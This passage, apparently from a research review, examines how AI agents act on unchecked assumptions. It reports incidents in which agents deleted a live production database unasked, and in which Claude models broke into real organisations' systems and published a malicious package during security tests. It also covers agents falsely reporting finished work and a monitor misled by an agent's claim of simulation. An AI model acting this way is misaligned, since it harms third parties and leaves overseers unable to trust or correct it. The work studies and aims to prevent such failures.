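Omitting the target did the most damage. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds. When the reference was vaguest, only 8.6% met this standard, and 75.1% affected the wrong object. About a third of actions did not meet the standard even when the target was named exactly, partly because some of those instructions were vague about the action.

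Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Under the expected-cost rule, though, an agent should need far more certainty before it acts on a shared production system.

When agents did ask a question, it was usually about the target. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a concrete question, since it can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. The program around the model also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini ended 31.8% of its runs in Codex with a question, compared with 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. The researchers guess that this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user.

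The scoring gives full credit for a lucky guess. If an agent picks one of three old branches at random and deletes the right one, the run counts as a safe success. The results therefore count only the wrong guesses, and the agents must have guessed more often than the results show.

### Whether a competent engineer would have asked

One objection to these benchmarks is that real people don't write instructions by deleting sentences from complete ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real issues that reviewers had judged too vague, and the real issues contained more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem. Their summaries thus contain less detail than most natural requests, which probably exaggerates how much performance an agent loses. It should also make the gaps easier to notice, so the agents' failure to notice them is more worrying.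 However, an agent could do well on the detection test just by treating short issues as incomplete, because the experiment included no short, complete issues.

Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase like "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting it could help them see that something was missing. Their final benchmark uses only deletion.

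Deleting a sentence from a request doesn't always remove information the model needs. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a program handles a stack of cards, and the annotators deleted a guarantee that the stack never runs out. The guarantee still follows from the rest of the request, which specifies that the stack starts with 100 cards and that there are at most 100 operations. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack, which contradicts the request. Fang and colleagues present this as a failure to ask a question, but the model didn't need to ask one.

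A related objection is that a good engineer often picks a sensible default instead of asking. The clarification scores in Fang and colleagues' benchmark penalise this, because they depend on whether the model asked the expected questions, even if its code was right. Pu and colleagues deal with the problem better by identifying details that agents can infer. Their software-repair results also show that defaults can work well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and solved 79% of the incomplete tasks whether or not it could ask. But GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91% when it could ask, so asking about at least some of the missing details was useful.

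The objections weaken the exact figures more than the general finding. Zhou and colleagues used unaltered requests and still found that agents often missed unstated requirements. The appeal to sensible defaults is also weak for operations work. If three branches fit the description "the old one", a competent engineer would check before deleting any of them.

### What the agent reports at the end

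These benchmarks can show whether an agent asks before going ahead, but not whether it discloses the assumptions it makes when it doesn't ask. Vijayvargiya et al., Pu et al. and Fang et al. count questions and check the finished work. If an agent guesses wrong, adding "I assumed the takings include VAT" to its report doesn't improve its score. Ji et al. distinguish between questions, refusals and postponements, but only for runs in which the agent did nothing to the system. They score a wrong deletion the same whether or not the agent admits to it, which is reasonable when the deletion can't be undone.

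Zhou and colleagues give an agent credit for recovering a requirement if the requirement appears anywhere in the record of the run, even if it is missing from the message the user reads. The executive case in Pu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether an agent states its assumptions, because the agent was allowed to assume minor details. But the results cover the number of questions and the progress made, not whether the agent told the executive what it had assumed.

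Agents make some assumptions to get around obstacles. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent can't find the October spreadsheet and uses September's takings as an estimate. If it reports only that the VAT return is ready, it conceals both the missing file and the assumption that October was like September. Mentioning the missing file would at least prompt the shopkeeper to ask where the October figures came from.

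An agent's final report can also be false. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents to order, found that the coding agents sometimes claimed to have finished work when their own records showed otherwise. A benchmark for open assumptions would therefore have to compare the agent's report with the record of what it did. For the VAT return, the record would show which spreadsheet the agent opened and whether it divided the takings by 1.2, and the tester could check that the report mentions both.

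## Incidents in which an agent acted on an unchecked assumption

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It found a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. That volume held the live data, and Railway kept the backups in the same volume.

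The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. PocketOS resorted to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data after two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

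The agent apparently assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It could have checked which environments used the volume, read Railway's documentation or asked Crane. Under the rule for irreversible actions, even a small chance that the volume held live data was enough reason to ask.

The agent also assumed it was allowed to delete the volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, so it would have overstepped even if the volume had held only test data.

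If the agent had written "I assume this volume is used only for staging" and waited for approval before deleting it, Crane could have corrected both assumptions.

### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, and listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls the reply a written confession and treats it as proof of what went wrong inside the agent.

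The agent's later explanation, like any list of assumptions requested afterwards, is weak evidence of how it had reasoned. The agent could have written the same thing whether it had weighed the risk and gone ahead or had never thought about other environments. Knowing which happened matters for preventing a repeat, because a rule against guessing only helps an agent that notices it is guessing. What the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane's post reproduces only the command and the later explanation.

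In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs introduced the confession as the agent's response but attributed the quotation to Crane, which left its source unclear.

### The systems around the agent

Crane blames Cursor for advertising guardrails that didn't stop the deletion, and considers Railway's failures arguably worse. Railway's interface accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation. The agent used an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains, but Railway's tokens weren't limited to particular operations or environments, so this one could also delete live data. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens with narrow permissions, and backups stored separately from the original data. Crane argues that instructions in a prompt are only advice, so the systems the agent uses have to enforce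 the limits.

Those protections would work whatever an agent assumed, which is their advantage over marks. PocketOS had also made unchecked assumptions, since Crane writes that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Computing reports that some readers put more of the blame on PocketOS for trusting an agent with critical work.

### Four security tests with an open internet connection

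*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a detailed account of seven runs in Anthropic's own testing in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The prompts for the four challenges involved stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

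The prompts included the false statement "You have no internet access", presented as fact. Given that statement, a model could reasonably infer that any system it reached was part of the exercise. But the prompts didn't define which systems were in scope, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough to turn up plenty of evidence that the statement was false.

| Model | Premise it acted on | Evidence against the premise | How it treated the premise |
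|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | Its own remark that they might be unrelated | Almost never questioned it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company was in scope | A live site with real users, and no grant of permission | Almost never questioned it |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica | Genuine security certificates | Tested it and misread the results |
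| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Real domains, and outside systems that reacted to its actions | Repeated it and never tested it systematically |

A transcript shows what a model did but not which evidence led it to act that way. Anthropic therefore ran resampling experiments, in which researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, changed something in it, and had the model continue from there many times. A second model graded whether each continuation still included the harmful action. If adding a sign that a website is real doesn't change how often the model attacks it, the attack probably didn't depend on the model thinking the website was fake.

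The method has two limits. Another Claude model had to make up the tool outputs for longer continuations, and the model being tested always started from a transcript in which it had already begun to go wrong.

### Permission that nobody had given

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the session, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name. It attacked that company's website, downloaded user records and deleted an account.

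When researchers interrupted the transcript to ask, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time it also answered that it had authorisation. The reasons it gave were that it could reach the site from the exercise network and that the names matched. In resampled runs, its reasoning included doubts about who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

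Anthropic then changed the evidence about each premise separately:

| Change to the transcript | Continuations that still engaged the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A domain record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

After the notice, most of the remaining activity was limited to reading pages and data. Only 2% of continuations went further, compared with 21% before. The attack therefore depended on the assumption about permission, and the model dropped that assumption when something contradicted it.

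Requiring the agent to name a source for each mark might have exposed the problem earlier, because it would have had nothing to enter under "authorised by" before attacking a new target. When researchers asked the model who specifically had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover such a system. The question was leading, however, since it also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant.

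The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption in January 2026. It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for stopping didn't work. Eventually it broke into a third party's machine, which it assumed was part of the exercise. It considered that the machine might be unrelated in only 1% of its passages of reasoning, and it never questioned whether it was authorised. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth than the others. The incident suggests that an agent needs a working way to decline a task, because otherwise it may adopt a poor premise to have something left to do.

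### A check that gave the wrong answer

The internal research model reached the public internet while looking for its target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It did check whether this internet was real, using roughly 50,000 tokens (word-pieces), but concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into one of them.

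The model found some evidence that the system was real, such as genuine security certificates, and some that it was simulated, such as replies that seemed to arrive too fast for a real network. In its reasoning, the model classed 31% of the observations as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and most of the rest as ambiguous. When Anthropic showed the same observations one at a time to a fresh copy of the model, the copy classed 66% as signs of a real system. The original model repeated its mistake in 75% of replays, again deciding that the system was a simulation.

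Later the model recognised a real company's name and stopped, but when researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. It backed off every time when they added a sentence to its reasoning saying that the company was real.

Another experiment suggests why the model interpreted the evidence as it did. Researchers added an instruction that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. In the original run, if the model had concluded that the internet was real, it would have had a task it could neither finish nor abandon.

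### A premise that survived the evidence

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that this was happening in a simulation.

At one point the agent noted that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it acknowledged that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security scanners installed the package, the agent took them for scripted actors.

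When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown each tool output from the incident in isolation, they classed 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled the incoming evidence as real in 1% of actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address whether the output was real.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies hadn't read the prompt that denied internet access, and researchers asked them directly whether each output was real. The original model had to raise that question itself. But the prompt can't explain why the model's answers changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to the upload, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, almost none did. Its answers also varied with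 the audience. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question was supposedly a private note and 13% otherwise.

Resampling showed that the stated premise had little effect on what the model did. Anthropic added signs of a real network just before the model committed to its plan. The share of continuations noting that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, and even then 22% of continuations looked for a simulated way to upload it.

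Asking the model to justify itself could make it more confident that its target wasn't real. In one exchange, it put the chance that the target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Even 1% would have been too high for an action that could harm strangers. When the model had admitted some risk and was then challenged, it stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases. In 56%, it switched to saying it was certain that nothing was real.

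### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July 2026 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* six days later. The account described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". According to the account, the models had been told that they had no internet access, so they believed, arguably with good reason, that the real systems were simulated. The main evidence for this belief was that they kept stating it in their reasoning.

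In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements. The resampling and the fresh copies had given it evidence that didn't rely on the model's own account. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. In July Anthropic had also found it encouraging that the internal model, the most recent of the three, stopped by itself, but the 5.5% result makes that look more like luck.

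There was still an operational failure, and Anthropic still believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the incidents. The new explanation also does not establish that Mythos 5 was lying. Tools for reading the model's activations found a "this is real" signal in 19% of the actions where it called the environment simulated, but these tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive.

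Anthropic was assessing its own models, so outside evidence matters, and a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports the revised account. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Its testers had deliberately enabled internet access (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026), so a misconfigured connection can't explain this incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for calling its targets simulated, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They found similar results in models from other developers.

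METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. As of early December 2026, it had published no findings from that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR released in October, relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report.

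### When stating the assumption doesn't help

Opus 4.7 never examined its assumption about permission. Requiring it to write the assumption down with a source could plausibly have changed what it did. Mythos 5, however, had written its assumption down hundreds of times and continued anyway. By then it was using the assumption as a justification, so marking it again would only have repeated that justification.

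The shopkeeper's assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose it writes "assuming the takings include VAT" beside every figure, then finds a column headed "VAT to add" and dismisses it as a leftover from an old template. The label still describes the assumption accurately, but the assumption is no longer reasonable, and a reader who sees only the label can't know that.

An agent's stated premises can also mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor, a second model that looks for dangerous behaviour after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because the agent's talk of a simulation led it to classify them as permitted. When researchers removed the agent's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

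Whoever checks a stated assumption should therefore look at the evidence before reading the agent's argument. A fresh copy of the same model may be enough for a first check, because the copies read the outputs so differently. It would also help to make the agent state in advance what would prove it wrong, as intelligence analysts are expected to do where appropriate under *ICD 203*. An agent that had written "a genuine security certificate would mean this is real" might find the certificate harder to dismiss, although none of these experiments tested that.

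A limit on an agent's actions doesn't depend on what the agent believes. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately 90% of the time, but if the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. A rule in the prompt can evidently become less effective within a few steps, which supports Crane's argument for building limits into the surrounding systems.

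### Newer models and added training

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to see whether the behaviour was a one-off. In one, the only way to capture the flag was outside the permitted scope, and graders looked for severely harmful actions such as breaking into a third party's system. In another, the model couldn't finish ordinary coding work without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in.

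| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in the first test, but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. The improvement on sandbox escapes is more consistent. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the software running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever one of these models took a severely harmful action in the first test, it had said, this time correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

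Anthropic found no single cause in training. It suggests that because many training tasks take place in simulations, a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

Anthropic found that training could reduce the bias. While developing Mythos 5, it had early versions of tasks that contained a genuine obstacle and rewarded the model only for accepting failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of the model with these tasks and one without them, then released the second, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5 as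 released.

The released version's training had also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which may explain part of that gap. The score is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Opus 4.7 scored slightly worse on average than Mythos 5 but took severely harmful actions in about a quarter as many simulated runs.

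## Rewarding a model for exposing a missing premise

Unlike Anthropic's obstacle tasks, most reinforcement learning on problems with known answers doesn't reward a model for accepting failure. A program gives the model 1 if its final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no reward for pointing out that a problem can't be solved.

Suppose the training set contained many requests like the shopkeeper's, and the takings included VAT in nine out of ten. Answering £50,000 would score 0.9 on average, while asking about VAT, declining or giving a formula would score 0. Adding "assuming the takings include VAT" wouldn't raise the score, because the program checks only the figure. Such training reinforces guessing and doesn't encourage the model to mark its assumptions. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that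 a lucky guess earns an agent as much reward as an answer backed by evidence, so the reward can't teach the agent to recognise when it knows enough to answer.

### Making problems with a known gap

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, train models on problems that lack a premise and reward them for how they respond. They call the method ACA-RL, after the three responses in the title. It needs a large supply of problems with one known gap each, which a pipeline of language models makes from solvable ones:

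1. A model splits a problem into background, conditions and question. It then writes out the solution as a graph, with arrows showing which conditions and intermediate results each step depends on.
2. It picks a condition on the path to the answer and removes or alters it. It might delete a number, replace an exact relationship with a vague one, or narrow a definition so that it no longer covers the question.
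3. It rewrites the problem in fluent prose, so that nothing seems to be missing.
4. A filter discards the problem if the original reasoning was faulty or if the new version can still be solved.
5. The pipeline stores the new problem with a note of what is missing.

In one example, a contest has ten problems, and each right answer gains 5 points while each wrong one loses 2. Olivia answers all ten and scores 29. If c is the number of right answers, then 5c − 2(10 − c) = 29, so c = 7. The altered version says only that right answers add points and wrong ones subtract them, so seven is only one possible answer. Olivia got three right if a right answer gains 12 points and a wrong one loses 1, but nine right if a right answer gains 4 and a wrong one loses 7.

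The pipeline produced 120,000 of these problems. Human experts labelled 556 candidates to test the filter, and found that 94.4% of those it accepted lacked a necessary premise. About one in 18 accepted problems was therefore still solvable, and training on these would reward a model for asking about something it had already been told.

### Five responses and their rewards

During training, a second model sorts each reply to an incomplete problem into one of five classes, and the class determines the reward.

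| Class | Reply to the altered contest problem | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | How many points does a right answer gain, and how many does a wrong one lose? | 1.0 |
| Conditional answer | (29 + 10b) ÷ (a + b), if a right answer gains a points and a wrong one loses b | 0.6 |
| Abstain | The scoring rule is missing, so the number can't be worked out. | 0.3 |
| Explicit assumption | Seven, assuming 5 points for a right answer and 2 off for a wrong one | −0.3 |
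| Silent fabrication | Seven | −1.0 |

The last two replies lose reward even though they match the answer to the original problem, so the model no longer benefits from a lucky guess. About 30% of the training problems are missing a premise. The rest are complete, and the model earns reward for answering them correctly, which discourages it from asking every time.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a model 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if a verifier confirms that it correctly named the missing information. ACA-RL's formula has no separate term for naming the missing information, so the method relies on the judge to reject a question about the wrong detail.

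### What the training changed

Tong and colleagues tested the models on 274 new problems with gaps, which three human experts had checked. A response scores 100 for asking about the gap, 75 for a conditional answer, 50 for abstaining, 25 for an explicit assumption and 0 for silent fabrication. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and its accuracy on two sets of ordinary problems, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and AIME 2024 (a difficult math competition).

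| Training | Incomplete problems (score) | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 83.69% | 37.08% |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 8.66 | 93.85% | 64.58% |
| Also rewarded for "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02% | 63.33% |
| ACA-RL | 51.73 | 91.50% | 64.16% |

Answer-only training made the model much better at mathematics but much worse at handling gaps. Every response except silent fabrication scores at least 25, so an average of 8.66 means that the model silently made something up at least 65% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter version fell even further, from 29.20 to 5.29. But a Llama model's score rose slightly, from 3.28 to 6.18. Unlike Llama, the Qwen models had first been fine-tuned on the researchers' own data, and answer-only training may have undone some of what they learned there.

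The score of 51.73 is only slightly above the 50 that a program would get on this benchmark by declining every problem, though such a program would be useless for ordinary mathematics. The comparison with "I don't know" training also favors ACA-RL, because the benchmark uses the same categories as ACA-RL's reward, and a model that perfectly learned to say "I don't know" could score only 50. Tong and colleagues accept that the margin should be read as a gain under their own scoring scheme. Still, ACA-RL scored higher in all nine comparisons across three models and three sets of incomplete problems, by between 0.3 and 7.8 points.

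The researchers also counted simple refusals on the other two sets, after adding an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model didn't know the answer. The model with "I don't know" training declined 95% and 91%, compared with 91% and 85% for ACA-RL. Even the answer-only model declined 74% of one set and 52% of the other, though it had scored only about 9 out of 100 on both without the instruction. It could apparently detect many of the gaps, and answer-only training had mainly changed its default behaviour. Prompting isn't a dependable remedy, though, because a different prompt asking for expressions of uncertainty scored only 9.58 on the main benchmark.

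Qwen3-8B scored 2.35 percentage points lower on GSM8K and 0.42 points lower on AIME with ACA-RL than with answer-only training. The larger Qwen model scored 4.24 points lower on GSM8K and slightly higher on AIME. Everyday word problems like those in GSM8K omit many details, so a model trained to look for gaps may find some that don't matter.

The share of incomplete problems in the training set has a large effect. In shorter runs with 10,000 problems, the results were:

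| Share of incomplete problems | Incomplete problems (score) | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.28 | 92.49% | 63.33% |
| 30% | 43.79 | 90.14% | 60.83% |
| 50% | 53.19 | 82.10% | 52.56% |

Raising the share from 30% to 50% improves the score on incomplete problems by nine points and lowers each of the other scores by about eight. The best share presumably depends on how often real requests have gaps that matter, and such gaps are probably more common in a shop's accounts than in an exam.

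Refusals appeared early in training, and questions and conditional answers gradually replaced some of them. Each exercise ended when the model asked a question and received its reward of 1.0, so it never practiced using a reply.

### Whether declining should beat a stated assumption

Under this scheme, a model would earn 0.3 for answering "I can't give a figure, because the spreadsheet doesn't show whether takings include VAT". It would lose 0.3 for answering "£50,000, assuming the takings include 20% VAT", although most shopkeepers would find that answer more useful.

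The ranking makes sense for the contest problem. Nothing in the problem favours 5 and 2 over 12 and 1, so an answer of seven is useless even if the model admits to inventing the scoring rule. Also, if stated assumptions earned a positive reward, a model could add "assuming" to every guess and never learn to ask. A judge that only sorts replies into classes wouldn't distinguish a sensible default from an arbitrary one.

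In office work, a sensible default is often right. A bookkeeper who refused to give a figure until someone confirmed the VAT treatment would be unhelpful. Defaults can be reasonable in mathematics too. In another of the altered problems, two equations contain the letter z where the original had c, but the question still asks for pairs (b, c). Many readers would assume the z is a typo, solve the problem with c and say that they had done so, but that reply would also lose 0.3.

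Some good replies don't fit the classes. The reply "£50,000, assuming the takings include VAT; if they don't, £60,000" states an assumption but also gives an answer for each case. The published definition of a conditional answer requires a variable and a formula. The reply would earn −0.3 or 0.6, depending on how the judge reads that definition.

The penalty is milder when a model isn't sure whether anything is missing. Suppose that a correct answer to a complete problem earns 1 even with an unnecessary assumption attached, that a question about a complete problem earns 0, and that the model can solve every complete problem. If u is the chance that the problem is incomplete, the expected rewards are:

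- answering silently: 1 − 2u
- answering with a stated assumption: 1 − 1.3u
- asking: u

Stating the assumption is then always better than silence, and it is better than asking as long as u is below about 43%. So the scheme may still encourage stated assumptions in doubtful cases, but it discourages them when the gap is obvious, no matter how good the default is.

### Basing the reward on the cost of an error

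A reward could instead reflect how much time the user loses to each reply, as in the expected-cost rule for choosing whether to ask. The table uses the same invented numbers as that rule and adds a figure of 12 minutes for a refusal, since the user has to work out what to supply and then repeat the request. It counts the same number of minutes for an error in the contest problem as for an error in the VAT figure.

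| Gap | Chance the default is wrong | Assume silently | Assume and say so | Ask | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 or £50k | 50%, but harmless | 0 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| VAT in the takings | 10% | 6 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Contest scoring rule | 99% | 59 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| New bank details, payment already made | 1% | 60 | 61 | 8 | 12 |

For the contest problem, these values rank the four replies in the same order as ACA-RL does. For the VAT figure, stating the assumption is best and declining is worst. Declining beats stating the assumption only if the default is wrong more than 55% of the time. ACA-RL's ranking is therefore reasonable for the problems it was designed for, but it would need changing for an office assistant.

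The developer could set the reward to minus the number of minutes lost. The training data would then need realistic variation in the hidden premise. If the takings included VAT in every example, a model that assumed this without saying so would always succeed, and training would again teach it to leave assumptions unstated. The developer could create ten versions of the shop's accounts, with takings that exclude VAT in one of them, and score each reply by the minutes lost in its version. A reply that gave £50,000 without stating the assumption would lose no time in nine versions and 60 minutes in the tenth.

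Unlike ACA-RL, this approach needs estimates of how often defaults are wrong and how harmful the errors are. Such estimates are unreliable for payments to new accounts, so a fixed penalty for not asking would be safer there.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tried a simple form of weighting by importance. They removed details from descriptions of pictures and had an assistant question a simulated user to recover them. A language model gave each detail a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it should affect the picture. The weighted score is

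total weight of the details recovered ÷ total weight of the details removed

If the missing details have weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, recovering the first two scores 93%, compared with 67% if all three count equally. In practice, weighted and equal scoring gave the same ranking in every evaluation, so the researchers trained with equal weights. That may be partly because their procedure was more likely to remove important details. Weights should matter more when one missing detail would affect the user far more than another.

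### Rewarding good questions

Several other methods concentrate on asking. They differ mainly in what makes a question count as good.

The simplest approach is to have another model judge the question. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations about travel and restaurant bookings. The model was rewarded for using the required format and for asking questions that the judge found relevant, clear and specific. When the trained model made bookings for a simulated user, its success rate was 46.17%, up from 25.63%, and its conversations were shorter.

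Reinforcement learning may not have been necessary. Training the same model on pairs of conversations, one that succeeded with a clarifying question and one that failed without it, reached 45.73%. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalize needless questions, and that they trained and tested on the same portion of the underlying dataset.

A judge can like a question that produces nothing useful, so Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, based the reward on the information needed to answer the question. They took professional writing tasks from 25 fields and hid the recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished document from the model. A question earned 1 if the simulated user needed at least one hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o then wrote the document using the answers.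 Documents based on the trained model's questions met 65% of the requirements on average, compared with 50% for the untrained model. In a small comparison of 30 pairs, human raters preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and those of OpenAI's o3-mini 20% of the time.

This reward gives full marks for a question even if the hidden sentence it asks about is trivial. It can also encourage a model to ask the user to do the work. When asked to plan a Year 2 maths course, the trained model asked how it could create a flexible framework for the lessons. The simulated user had the hidden procedure and could answer, but a teacher might reply that this was what they wanted help with. The researchers also based the marking checklist on requirements in the hidden text, so a model could do well by getting the user to reveal them. Huang and colleagues tested the method on only one benchmark.

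Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure how much the user's reply helps. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. The copy estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the gain is

log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If a reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.42. In one test, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table had figures for 2018 and 2019. Asking "Could you provide more context?" only made the user repeat the request, while asking which period they meant led directly to the right figure.

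The gain rewards useful questions but can't penalise a model for failing to ask one. So CIGAsk adds 0.3 to the reward when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, the 7-billion-parameter model never asked before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it asked about 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. Its answers also improved, scoring 0.795 instead of 0.581 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Without the bonus and penalties, it asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous requests.

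Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. At those rates, roughly 60% of the model's clarifying questions would be about requests that were already clear. The same training worked better on a Gemma model, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. The method also needs data that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, and a simulated user that answers sensibly. When Li and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model as the user, its replies often contradicted the intent it had been assigned, and the trained model asked for clarification on only 46.2% of ambiguous requests.

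Pranav M R and colleagues reward the assistant for the share of missing details that appear in its final description. With one question allowed per missing detail, training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the model could not ask questions, the share was about 14% both before and after training, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than from guessing better.

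They also tested the assistant on 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a person looked at a picture, described it and answered as many questions as they liked. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and got descriptions and pictures closer to the original. The questions were longer, but the rounds were about a minute and a half shorter. This is better evidence than the other three methods have, since real people answered the questions.

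The study covered only picture descriptions and one trained model, and the participants could see exactly what they were trying to get. It also doesn't show that the assistant could judge when to stop asking, because it asked a question every turn until the participant chose to stop. In simulations where the trained assistant could make that choice, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

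None of these four rewards covers what the assistant should do when information is still missing. If the user stops answering after three questions, the assistant has to guess the rest, and it earns nothing extra for marking those guesses as assumptions.

### Acting on a stated belief

A model can also describe a gap correctly and then ignore it, as Mythos 5 did. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) addresses this by having the model first state whether a question is answerable, then giving it extra reward if what it does next agrees with that statement.

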